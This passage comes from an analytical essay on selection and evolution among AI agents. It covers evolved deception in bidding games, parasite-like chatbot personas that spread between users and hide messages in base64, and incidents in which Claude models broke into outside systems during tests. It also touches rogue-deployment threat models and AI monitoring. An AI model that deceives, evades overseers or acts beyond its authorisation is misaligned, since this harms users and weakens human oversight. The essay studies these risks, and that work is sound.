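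Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the problem of interpreting such results remains. In Claude's best run, survivors gave more than discarded agents in six generations, which suggests that selection often favored generosity. This difference corresponds to the growth term of the Price equation. But new agents also frequently gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, which corresponds to the within-lineage term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out a mutation bias towards generosity.

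The agents were also told that they should maximize their resources and that the best half would survive, so a new agent could improve a strategy by reasoning about the game, which would count as learning. Chance at the start may also have mattered. Cooperation took off in the three Claude runs where first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, but not in the two where they gave away 44% and 47%.

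Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, separated copying from reasoning more cleanly. They had three models write thousands of game strategies as computer code, half of them under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to benefit the group. They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, "selfish" or "collective". The users' agents played games about problems such as paying for a public good or harvesting a shared resource. After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with a random other user and copied that user's model and attitude with this probability:

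1 / (1 + e^−(other user's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies the other user 52.5% of the time when their own payoff is 0.1 lower, and 47.5% of the time when it is 0.1 higher. This small difference adds up over 2,000 generations.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the collective attitude at the end | 18% to 56% | 9% to 19% |
| Total payoff, from worst possible (0%) to best possible (100%) | 57% to 91% | 4% to 23% |

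The ranges cover 100 runs of each of three games. Random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions, so the collective share would average 50% without selection. The low shares in large groups are therefore good evidence of selection. The simulated users copied whatever scored better, and the group did badly as a result, although no user intended this.

Group size matters because cooperators do well when grouped together. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, but this almost never happens with groups of 64.

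Selection can also favor cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Its agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can punish each other for cheating. In Willis and colleagues' games, agents saw only how many others cooperated, so they couldn't punish a particular cheater. The two results are compatible, and together they count against any general claim that selection among AI agents produces selfishness.

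Some researchers deliberately use market selection to produce useful agents. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the chance to act, and those that bid more than their work earns lose money until the market removes them. The paper proves that, if payoffs are stable, this process pushes the surviving bids towards the value of the best available specialist. Bankruptcy and replacement drive this market, as in the simulated arithmetic market. Whether they produce useful agents depends on how closely payments track usefulness.

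### Language models that produce their own offspring

In all these experiments, an outside program copies the agents. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze built tiny language models that do more of the copying themselves. Each model writes out a string of text that serves as its genome. The environment runs the string as a program, and the program trains a new model to write out the same string. Mistakes in writing the string are the mutations.

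Hintze gave each of 100 models the same amount of computing power. A model that needed less of it to train could produce more offspring, and Hintze drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. No one scored the models, so the experiment is closer to an ecosystem scenario than the simulated market is, although Hintze designed the environment and the first genome.

Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations spread to every working model. The experiment had only one population, which shrank to about ten working models early on, so a mutation with no effect could have spread by chance. But Hintze also measured the mutations' effects. The original model made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts, a descendant with the first mutation made 12 in 21, and one with both made 21 in 25.

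In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to train a new model, without checking whether the offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Selection had favored the trait Hintze measured over the ability to produce working offspring, much as the token market favored short answers over correct ones.

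Traits that are not under selection can decay. Hintze followed a single line of models that carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which had no effect on reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. A safety instruction in a prompt could erode in the same way if a model kept rewriting the prompt and nobody checked that the instruction was still there.

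Selection can also stop evolution. In another experiment, models copied their parameters directly, and a line of code made random changes to each copy. In 12 separate populations, nearly all working models came to write this line so that it did nothing, and they then made perfect copies. Seeing the same change in 12 populations is much better evidence of selection than seeing it in one.

### Experiments that show learning instead

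Several papers use evolutionary language for changes that involve no differential copying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts by describing their abilities to a client, who could not check the claims. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. Success and deception then both increased across six models. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deceptive claims rose from 64% to 78%.

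Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that a few agents using another strategy could not spread in a population of deceivers. They did not test this. No agent replaced another or left more copies of itself, so the agents changed by learning. To test for selection, a researcher could keep each agent's instructions fixed, copy the instructions of the winners, and see whether honest agents die out. Agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty often won too, although they still made some deceptive claims, so there is some reason to doubt that honest agents would die out.

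In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. They tested two training methods and measured five kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and kind of content.

Both exceptions involved disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts. After training with one of the methods, Llama beat its original version in 52.4% of comparisons, and its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen, trained the same way, won 57.5% of comparisons, but its disinformation rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A researcher who tested only one of the two models would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

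The audience chose between messages, and training then changed the model that had written them. Under the definitions used here, this is learning.

Agents can also change their behavior as soon as their situation changes. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure. The attacks disappeared when all agents survived but had to compete for mates. The paper attributes the agents' behavior to what the underlying model learned in training. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) similarly traces survival-like behavior in a simulated world to the human writing in the training data.

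The table sorts the main experiments by what people or programs copied.

| Experiment | What spread or survived unequally | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts of profitable agents | Selection, for three of the four changes |
| Willis and colleagues | Models and attitudes of better-paid users | Selection |
| *Self-Replicating Language Models* | Models that made more working copies | Selection, for copying accuracy |
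| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies of the richer half | Unclear: selection, learning and mutation bias could all contribute |
| Gurkan and colleagues | Nothing | Mutation bias |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing | Learning |
| El and Zou | Messages, but not models | Learning |

### Designing a stronger experiment

The first precaution is to hide the incentives from the agents, because agents that know which behavior is rewarded can adopt it without any selection. To measure this effect, a researcher could run the simulated market twice, once with the payment rules hidden and once with agents that know them. Any extra change in the second run would come from how the agents, or the model that rewrites their prompts, used that knowledge.

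The sample size for statistical tests is the number of populations, not the number of agents, because agents in one population share ancestors and are not independent. With five populations, the before-and-after test that Pilgrim and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction. With ten, it can reach 0.002. Extra populations need not be expensive, since a run of the cooperation game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Vallinder and Hughes $10.21.

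Researchers should also register the traits and the main comparisons before they start, as Vaid did in his experiments on imitation, because whether a result is significant can depend on how many tests were planned. The neutral rise in accuracy had a p-value of 0.039 before correction for the 12 tests in the paper and 0.117 afterwards, so a researcher who had registered it as the only test would have called it significant. Pilgrim and colleagues also used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. This is a sensible use of a pilot, but it makes a repeat with settings fixed in advance valuable.

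That repeat should use several base models, because all the agents in the simulated market ran on Sonnet 4.6. The correlation between length and accuracy and the bias in rewriting could differ in other models. A researcher could also give the evolved prompts to a different model. If the "silent calculator" prompt made that model inaccurate too, the harmful trait could survive a change of base model.

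Finally, the researcher should test the evolved agents under identical conditions to see whether they inherited different behavior or were only responding to different surroundings. The simulated market has this check built in, because its agents never see the market they are in.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Pilgrim and colleagues describe their market as one set of sufficient conditions for AI agents to evolve. The market shows that selection can produce a harmful trait even when no agent pursues its own interests and nobody rewards the harm. It doesn't show that any company's agents meet the same conditions.

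The most important difference is probably that customers often notice wrong answers. The published averages allow a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose a market charged for both length and errors. An agent like those at the end of the accuracy market would pay for 443 tokens and be wrong 6% of the time, while one like those at the end of the token market would pay for 160 tokens and be wrong 90% of the time. The accurate agent would be more profitable if each error cost more than about 337 units. If the fine were 500 units, customers would have to catch about two-thirds of errors for the accurate agent to be more profitable. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets with mixed incentives, which could check this prediction.

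Companies also rarely copy prompts the way the program does. The program always picks a parent from the five most profitable agents, and the model that rewrites prompts has no information about what makes them profitable. A company's engineers usually edit a prompt for a reason and may keep an unprofitable one because an important customer likes it. To apply the result to a company, a researcher would need the company's records of which prompts it copied, why it copied them, and how often anyone checked the answers.

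The experiments also provide little evidence of how quickly selection would act in practice. The market's 25 rounds could correspond to days or years of business, and Willis and colleagues say their results don't predict how long real users would take to reach the same outcome.

Compute is still a barrier to experiments in which models train their own offspring. Hintze had a language model with 0.6 billion parameters train a copy of itself from scratch. After about two days on a specialized chip, the copy beat guessing on benchmarks by only about a third as much as its parent did. He estimates that training 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Copying a prompt takes almost no compute, so experiments on selection among prompts don't face this barrier.

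## Testing whether user-harming traits persist because they spread

In the simulated market, wrong answers became common as a side effect of selection for short ones. In some selection arguments, harm to users is instead the reason a trait can persist, because the harm helps it spread. Biologists have a theory of this for parasites, and it predicts how much harm selection should favor. In 2025 and 2026, two writers applied ideas from parasitology to "spiral personas", chatbot characters that encourage their users to spread them.

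### How much harm selection favors in a parasite

A parasite that takes more from its host can produce more offspring, but it may also kill the host sooner and have less time to spread. Biologists call this the *virulence-transmission tradeoff*, where virulence means harm to the host. They measure a parasite's success by R0, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects when almost everyone is still susceptible:

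R0 = b(a) / (m + g + a)

- a is the virulence, the rate at which the infection kills hosts.
- b(a) is the rate at which an infected host infects others, which depends on a.
- m is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
- g is the rate at which hosts recover.

The denominator is the total rate at which infections end, so an average infection lasts 1/(m + g + a). Suppose b is the square root of a, and m + g is 0.2 per month.

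| Virulence (a) | New infections per month (b) | Average length of infection | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 4 months | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.5 months | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 month | 0.89 |

The middle parasite does best. A small increase d in a raises the top of the fraction by a proportion of about d/(2a) and the bottom by d/(m + g + a). The fraction is largest when these are equal, which means 2a = m + g + a, so the best virulence is a = m + g. If m + g doubles to 0.4, the best virulence also doubles, because a parasite gains less by sparing a host that it will soon lose anyway.

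The square root is only one possible curve. If b is proportional to a raised to a power c between 0 and 1, the best virulence is (m + g) × c/(1 − c). This equals m + g for the square root, where c is 0.5, and a quarter of m + g when c is 0.2. The best virulence still rises with m + g, but its level depends on the curve, which someone has to measure. If harm doesn't help transmission, the best virulence is zero.

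The myxoma virus is the classic example. When scientists released it in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, somewhat less deadly strains had become the most common. The deadliest strains killed rabbits before mosquitoes could carry the virus far, and the mildest produced too little virus in the skin for mosquitoes to pick up.

### Translating the terms for AI

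For a chatbot persona, the host is a user and the chatbot they talk to.

| Term | Meaning for a persona |
|---|---|
| a | Rate at which users drop out because the persona harmed them, for example because they are in hospital |
| b(a) | Rate at which one user's activity leads new users to adopt the persona |
| m | Rate at which users drop out for unrelated reasons, such as the developer retiring the model |
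| g | Rate at which users stop believing in the persona |

The formula then predicts that replacing models faster favors personas that do more harm. Suppose 5% of users recover each month and a model stays in service for two years on average. With the square-root curve, the most successful persona would drive away about 9% of its users per month. If models lasted one year on average, it would drive away about 13%.

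This prediction holds only if retiring a model ends the persona. If users take the persona to another model, m hardly changes. The number of cases also has to be roughly stable. While a persona is spreading quickly, the variant with the highest growth rate, b(a) − (m + g + a), wins. With the curve used here, that rate is highest when a is 0.25, whatever m and g are, so replacing models faster doesn't change which variant wins.

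The formula also counts only harm that removes a user. If a persona leaves someone isolated and deluded but still posting every day, *a* is close to zero. The tradeoff therefore does not limit some of the harms that worry people most, such as dependence.

### Exceptions to the tradeoff

Some parasites do harm that doesn't help them spread. Poliovirus spreads mainly from the gut, and the paralysis it causes in fewer than 1% of infections doesn't help it reach new hosts. Tetanus bacteria live in soil, and patients don't pass them on. Some harm from chatbots may be accidental in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they therefore had to kill its employees. It's hard to see how this belief would help a persona reach new users.

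Competition inside a host can also favor more harm than the formula predicts. If several strains share a host, a strain that takes less from the host loses resources to one that takes more, and gains nothing from keeping the host alive.

The best level of harm also depends on how a parasite travels. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas uses this point to predict which personas will be the most harmful:

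| Route | Example for a persona | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting contact | A user talks to the same persona for months | Low, because the persona needs the user to keep coming back |
| Carrier | A user promotes the persona on Reddit or Discord | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
| Environment | A user uploads texts that later models train on | Highest, because the user's condition after uploading is irrelevant |
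| AI to AI | Chatbots pass the persona to each other | Unclear, because nothing selects against harm to people |

Douglas argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be friendly and sincere while the pattern that produces it harms the people who spread it. A test has to measure what happens to users, because the persona's tone doesn't show whether they are being harmed.

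### How Lopez found the spiral personas

The main evidence on these personas comes from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. A typical user reported in April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened". The user then introduced the persona on Reddit, and over the next months the chatbot wrote more and more of the account's posts. The personas shared many features, such as talking about spirals, recursion and AI rights, and using strings of alchemical symbols.

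Many users also distributed *seeds*, short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or *spores*, longer files meant to restore one particular persona. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Lopez wrote that about 30% of cases led to a project such as spreading seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights.

The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Lopez found almost no similar cases before January 2025, and a sudden increase at the start of April. She suspects that a March 27 update to GPT-4o caused the increase. The better-known update that made the model flatter users came at the end of April, too late to have started it.

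She guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), she later estimated that it was about 10,000 at one point in 2025. She extrapolated both figures from the people she could see.

A more serious problem for testing the tradeoff is that the sample includes only cases where the user posted in public. Suppose 1,000 people have such a persona and it harms half of them. If 20% of the harmed users post about it and 5% of the others do, a search of Reddit would find 100 harmed users and 25 unharmed ones. Harm would seem to affect 80% of users instead of 50%. Lopez judged that most of the personas were harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but her sample can't show how common harm is among users who never post. She also had no comparison group and did not interview the users.

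### Whether the personas descend from one another

Selection requires heredity, so a persona that grows from a seed should resemble the persona that produced the seed more than it resembles other spiral personas. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. This suggests that seeds have some effect, but it doesn't show that they pass on traits specific to the personas that produced them. Douglas mentions that prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, may be a better comparison than viruses. A prion carries little information because the other protein could already misfold. A seed might likewise only trigger a character that the model has already learned.

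*The Persona Selection Model* explains how a model could have learned a user-harming trait. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. "Selection" here means choosing a character inside one model and involves no copying of systems. As evidence, they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a goal, and it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments. They consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal.

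Models trained to write insecure code misbehave in unrelated areas, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obedient one.

On this account, an awakening AI is the character that best fits a long conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. Models from different companies would produce similar personas because they learned from similar text. TechRepublic cites Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from the Assistant persona much more than conversations about coding did.

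Two observations favor this learning explanation. In the CivAI article, Lopez reports that GPT-4o produces spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement, and that personas usually seemed to arise spontaneously. She also produced similar behavior in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, according to TechRepublic. Gemma can't have learned the behavior from the posts of 2025, but it could have learned it from older texts, since commenters on Lopez's post trace the same themes to earlier chatbots, including Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona from early 2023.

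The persona selection model doesn't by itself explain why the increase came in April 2025 or why the symbol was a spiral. A change to GPT-4o would explain the date, but no one has a good explanation of the spiral.

Personas can also arise both spontaneously and by transmission, and R0 shows how much each contributes. If R0 is below 1, each chain of transmission dies out, and the personas persist only because new ones keep arising spontaneously. Suppose 1,000 users develop a persona spontaneously and R0 is 0.2. They pass it to 200 others, who pass it to 40, and so on, for a total of 1,250 cases. Transmission accounts for 250 of these, or 20%, which equals R0. A researcher could therefore estimate R0 by asking users whether they had seen a seed or another persona's posts before their own persona appeared.

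Lopez wrote in 2025 that in the few transcripts she had found, users had often started with a seed, but in 2026 she wrote that most cases seemed spontaneous. Brinsa (2026), drawing on a report in The Verge, says in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement, which suggests that few readers adopted a persona from them.

However, a fairly low rate of new cases would be enough to keep the personas going. In March 2026, Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025. If accounts stopped at a constant rate over those seven months, about 10% of the remaining accounts stopped each month, and an average account lasted about ten months. R0 would then reach 1 if each account produced one lasting new case every ten months. Counting the accounts that are still active can't show whether accounts produce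 new cases this often, because the active ones may all be old cases.

### Transmission through training data

Some users post long manifestos so that future models will train on them, and Douglas expects this route to cause the most harm. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) offers some evidence about it. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a dataset called "bliss", they gave it neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. In one case, the model wrote a text about becoming the Spiral and asked readers to share it.

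A persona can therefore resurface in documents that began with an unrelated subject, and another model could train on those documents. But an "idempotent" operation has no further effect when repeated. If repeated rounds of training mostly leave a persona unchanged, this route can preserve the persona without making it stronger or more harmful.

Commercial models would be harder to study because developers rarely disclose their training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 stories by 12 models. The models wrote some of the stories with an empty system prompt and others with the original Bing prompt that produced Sydney. A researcher could use the stories to check whether models trained after Sydney became famous reproduce more of the persona than the prompt itself contains.

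### Harm and spread among AI agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) measured how well harmful ideas spread between AI agents. The researchers gave one of six coding agents a prompt urging it to adopt a belief and pass it on. The beliefs included concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. The language model Kimi K2.5 had rewritten the prompts over several generations, and the researchers scored them by how well they spread. They counted an agent as infected if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file at the end.

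Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in an agent's system prompt made the agent almost immune.

The tradeoff assumes that harm increases transmission, at least up to a point. Here, harmful content reduced transmission, probably because developers train models to reject such content. This also weakens Douglas's argument that nothing selects against harm to people when chatbots pass personas to each other. The models' training can select against it, though much less in some models than in others.

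However, the experiment measured how harmful the ideas were, not how much they harmed the person using the agents. Agents that adopted the whale belief wrote code for translating whale calls instead of working on the assigned project. The researchers classed this belief as benign, but a user would have lost work because of it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed beliefs along chains of up to ten encounters. After each encounter, the agent kept its files but lost its conversation history. Some beliefs faded, while the urge to pass something on spread as readily as before. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about dependence on a type of computer and operating system. The researchers attribute this partly to agents retelling the message in their own words, which tended to make it more acceptable. This mutation bias can make a message less harmful without selection.

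The prompts that spread well often shared a style, with talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and mirrors, whatever belief they carried. This style resembles a spiral persona and may have emerged through selection, but Kimi might write this way whenever someone asks it for a belief that spreads, and it may have read spiral posts in training. A neutral control, in which Kimi rewrites the prompts for the same number of generations without scores, would separate these possibilities.

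### Scoring the parasitology predictions

In February 2026, Douglas made four predictions and said what would count against some of them. He expected distinct strains to develop within about a year, each suited to one route of transmission. He wrote that if spiral personas still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be "evidence against strong selection pressure". If individual personas used several routes, that would count against the whole comparison with parasites.

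| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strains specialize by route | More variety, but much of it comes from companies, and some personas use several routes | Not supported so far |
| Useful behaviors converge, while symbols such as spirals change | The behaviors had already converged in 2025, and the spiral is still central | Second half contradicted |
| Suppression leads to evasion within months | Posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, with no clear sign of new evasion | Not supported so far |
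| Harm divides into very mild and very severe cases | No survey covers both kinds | Cannot be scored |

The best evidence on variety is *Spiralware*, a survey by the psychiatrist Tom Pollak. It describes apps that speak as the user's "higher self", imitations of gurus, AI oracles and rituals that people copy into ordinary chatbots. Most of these are designed and sold as products, so design and demand explain them better than one strain splitting into several. Some also reach users by several routes at once. The Architect, a persona created by the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant, began as a free custom chatbot, moved to his own platform and then became a paid feature of a streaming service. Grant also consulted it at sacred places in Britain during a paid tour.

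The imagery has stayed much the same. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that communities interested in AI sentience are converging on shared images and themes centered on the spiral. Douglas had allowed for this by suggesting that the spiral might help personas spread, which makes the prediction about symbols harder to refute.

Uniformity is weaker evidence against selection than Douglas suggests. Strong selection can also make a population uniform, as it did in the simulated token market. Douglas expects variety only because he assumes that no persona can do well on every route. To find out whether selection caused the uniformity, a researcher would need to trace the seeds. Most current personas should descend from a single seed if it replaced the others, but they should have many separate origins if models keep producing the same character independently.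 Lopez's finding that some users were upset to see other people posting "their" insights fits separate origins better.

Lack of time alone is a poor explanation for the absence of strains. If a generation lasts two weeks, there are about 21 generations in the ten months from February to December 2026. In a large population, a variant with a 20% advantage could go from 10% to 84% of cases in that time. But this assumes that personas keep passing from user to user, and the population may have become too small for that. Douglas had a similar reservation and added that parasitology would not be very useful for predicting the phenomenon if it stayed small.

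TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports that posts about spirals dropped sharply after OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026. About half of Lopez's original accounts were still active, and newer models could still produce the behavior under some conditions. The drop is consistent with the personas depending on GPT-4o to produce new cases. If transmission between users had been enough to sustain the personas, they should have recovered on the other models that users had been moving them to since 2025. However, no one has published regular counts of new cases, so a small recovery could have gone unnoticed.

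There is also little evidence on evasion. In 2025, Lopez had already found personas exchanging messages in base64, a simple encoding that most people can't read. A test of the prediction would compare personas before and after a platform started blocking them, and check whether the ones that survived were less conspicuous before the blocking began.

### GPT-4o's flattery and its return to service

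GPT-4o is also a test case, because users' attachment to it kept it in service. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that critics had called "overly flattering or agreeable", according to an article Belshaw quotes in *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*. An AI-assisted forum post, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, says that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the version as too flattering, but the company released it anyway after test users came back more often. The post is weak evidence of what happened inside the company, but if it is right, OpenAI chose among versions partly by a measure that flattery improved, which is selection by a breeder. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI could also reverse that selection.

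OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes how users protested and the company restored the model on August 9 for subscribers to two paid plans. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested again, including by sending thousands of messages during a live interview with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The first protests kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months, so if fitness means time in service, users' attachment to the model increased its fitness.

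Demand is enough to explain most of this, since customers asked for a product and the company supplied it. They may not have been asking for flattery. According to Heidelberg University, users valued their history with GPT-4o and that it had learned how they communicated. One praised AI for having no bias or agenda, which suggests that this user didn't see its answers as flattery.

A selection explanation would add something if GPT-4o had helped to create the campaign that saved it. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" as saying that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. But the users might only have asked it to polish their complaints. Transcripts could show whether the user or the model first suggested a protest. If the model often did, a researcher could compare it with other models facing retirement. If the selection explanation is right,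 models that suggested protests should have stayed in service longer than models that users liked just as much but that didn't suggest them.

Longer service would make flattery more common in later models only if they inherited it, and the limited evidence suggests they did not. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit that gave ChatGPT models conversation starters about mania, conspiracies and similar topics, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often, but only GPT-5 did so more as a conversation went on. The audit also found that GPT-5's behavior through OpenAI's API reversed completely between August and October, so comparisons of flattery across models should record the date of every test.

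## Scoring the 2023 predictions

Hendrycks published his paper in March 2023, and some of his claims are specific enough to compare with what happened over the next 45 months. He gave few dates and called his main scenario hypothetical and "far from certain", so a scorer can usually check only whether events moved in the direction he described. Boudry and Friederich, who regard AI as domesticated, made contrary claims that a scorer can check the same way.

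Each claim needs one score for whether it had come true by late 2026 and another for whether selection was a better predictor of it than design, demand, learning or *ordinary competition*, in which firms adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals.

The second score is hard to award because Hendrycks uses "natural selection" so broadly. In appendix A.2, he writes that when people choose an AI to make it more competitive, this is easily interpreted as natural selection, and that nearly all industrial AI development would then qualify. On that reading, selection and ordinary competition lead to the same predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. In the table, selection therefore gets credit only if there is evidence that systems with a trait left more copies or stayed in use longer, and that the trait spread as a result.

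| Claim | Source | True by late 2026? | Did selection predict it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hand tasks to AI, and eventually strategic decisions | Hendrycks, 2.1.2 | Tasks yes, strategic decisions not shown | No, ordinary competition predicts it too |
| People check AI work less | Hendrycks, 2.1.2 | Partly | No, the growing volume of AI work could explain it |
| AI helps to build AI, and generations get shorter | Hendrycks, 2.1.2 and 2.5.3 | Yes, but generations still last months | No, this would speed up selection but is not a result of it |
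| Training rewards AIs for telling people what they want to hear | Hendrycks, 2.5.1 | Yes | No, this is a learning explanation |
| Deceptive AIs become more common | Hendrycks, 4.2.1 | Not in the one model line with suitable data | No |
| Power-seeking AIs gain ground | Hendrycks, 2.5.1 | Individual cases, but no measured trend | No |
| Competition keeps eroding safety | Hendrycks, 2.5.2 | Mixed | No, ordinary competition predicts it too |
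| AIs outcompete humans in the long run | Hendrycks, 5 | Too early to score | Too early to score |
| Developers weed out selfish and deceitful AIs | Boudry and Friederich, 3.4 | Partly | No, redesign explains the improvement |
| Buyers, regulators and courts make safety pay | Boudry and Friederich, 4.1 | Little evidence | Not scorable without data on buyers |

The claim that AIs will tell people what they want to hear needs more than one score. Hendrycks warned that when people try to reward an AI for being right, they reward it for saying what those people believe is right. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 seems to bear this out, but the mechanism he described is training within a single model, so the result supports learning as the explanation rather than natural selection.

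### Delegation and oversight

Hendrycks expects companies to give AIs more and more work, then open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire staff, and eventually the decisions that chief executives and politicians make now. The early part of this has happened. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the AI evaluation nonprofit concluded that AI is probably responsible for most of a recent increase in the speed of Anthropic's research. There is no similar evidence that AIs are making strategic decisions.

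Selection would have contributed if firms that delegated more had grown at the expense of firms that delegated less. METR studied only one company, so its assessment can't show whether this happened. Delegation would also spread without any firm displacing another if every firm began using AI to write code because it was cheap. Hendrycks similarly expects people to delegate because AIs are cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human workers.

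He also expects people to check AI work carefully at first, then stop checking after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Some evidence from 2026 fits this. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. In each run, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

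Anthropic increased its monitoring after the incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that an automatic filter flagged. People could not have read that many, so AI now does much of the monitoring. Nobody recorded what share of AI actions people checked in 2023, so a scorer can't say how far human oversight has declined.

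### Faster research and shorter generations

Hendrycks also claims that AIs will run the projects that develop new AIs, leaving humans with less influence over how later systems behave. He adds that the time between generations could become arbitrarily short, with AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times per hour.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On METR's main measure, an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure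 fell to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain the increase in pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accounts for about 40% of the current pace, so most of the progress still comes from other sources.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The company's own public statements would be a worse basis for a score. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February report did not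 adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey.

A rough count suggests that generations got shorter. Faster progress alone would not show this, because a developer could make larger improvements at the same intervals. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had moved through Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 by September. That is three steps in eight months, or one every two to three months, compared with about one every four months between March 2023 and August 2025. The count is approximate because it mixes two product lines. Both rates are far below thousands of changes per hour.

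Even a much higher rate would not show that selection was occurring. More generations give selection more opportunities, but Anthropic's engineers and their AI tools also make deliberate changes in each one. Boudry and Friederich argue in section 3.6 that AIs that plan their own improvement would not undergo blind selection either. People at Anthropic still decide which models to train and release, so the models remain domesticated by the criterion of control over reproduction.

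### One claim from wording to verdict

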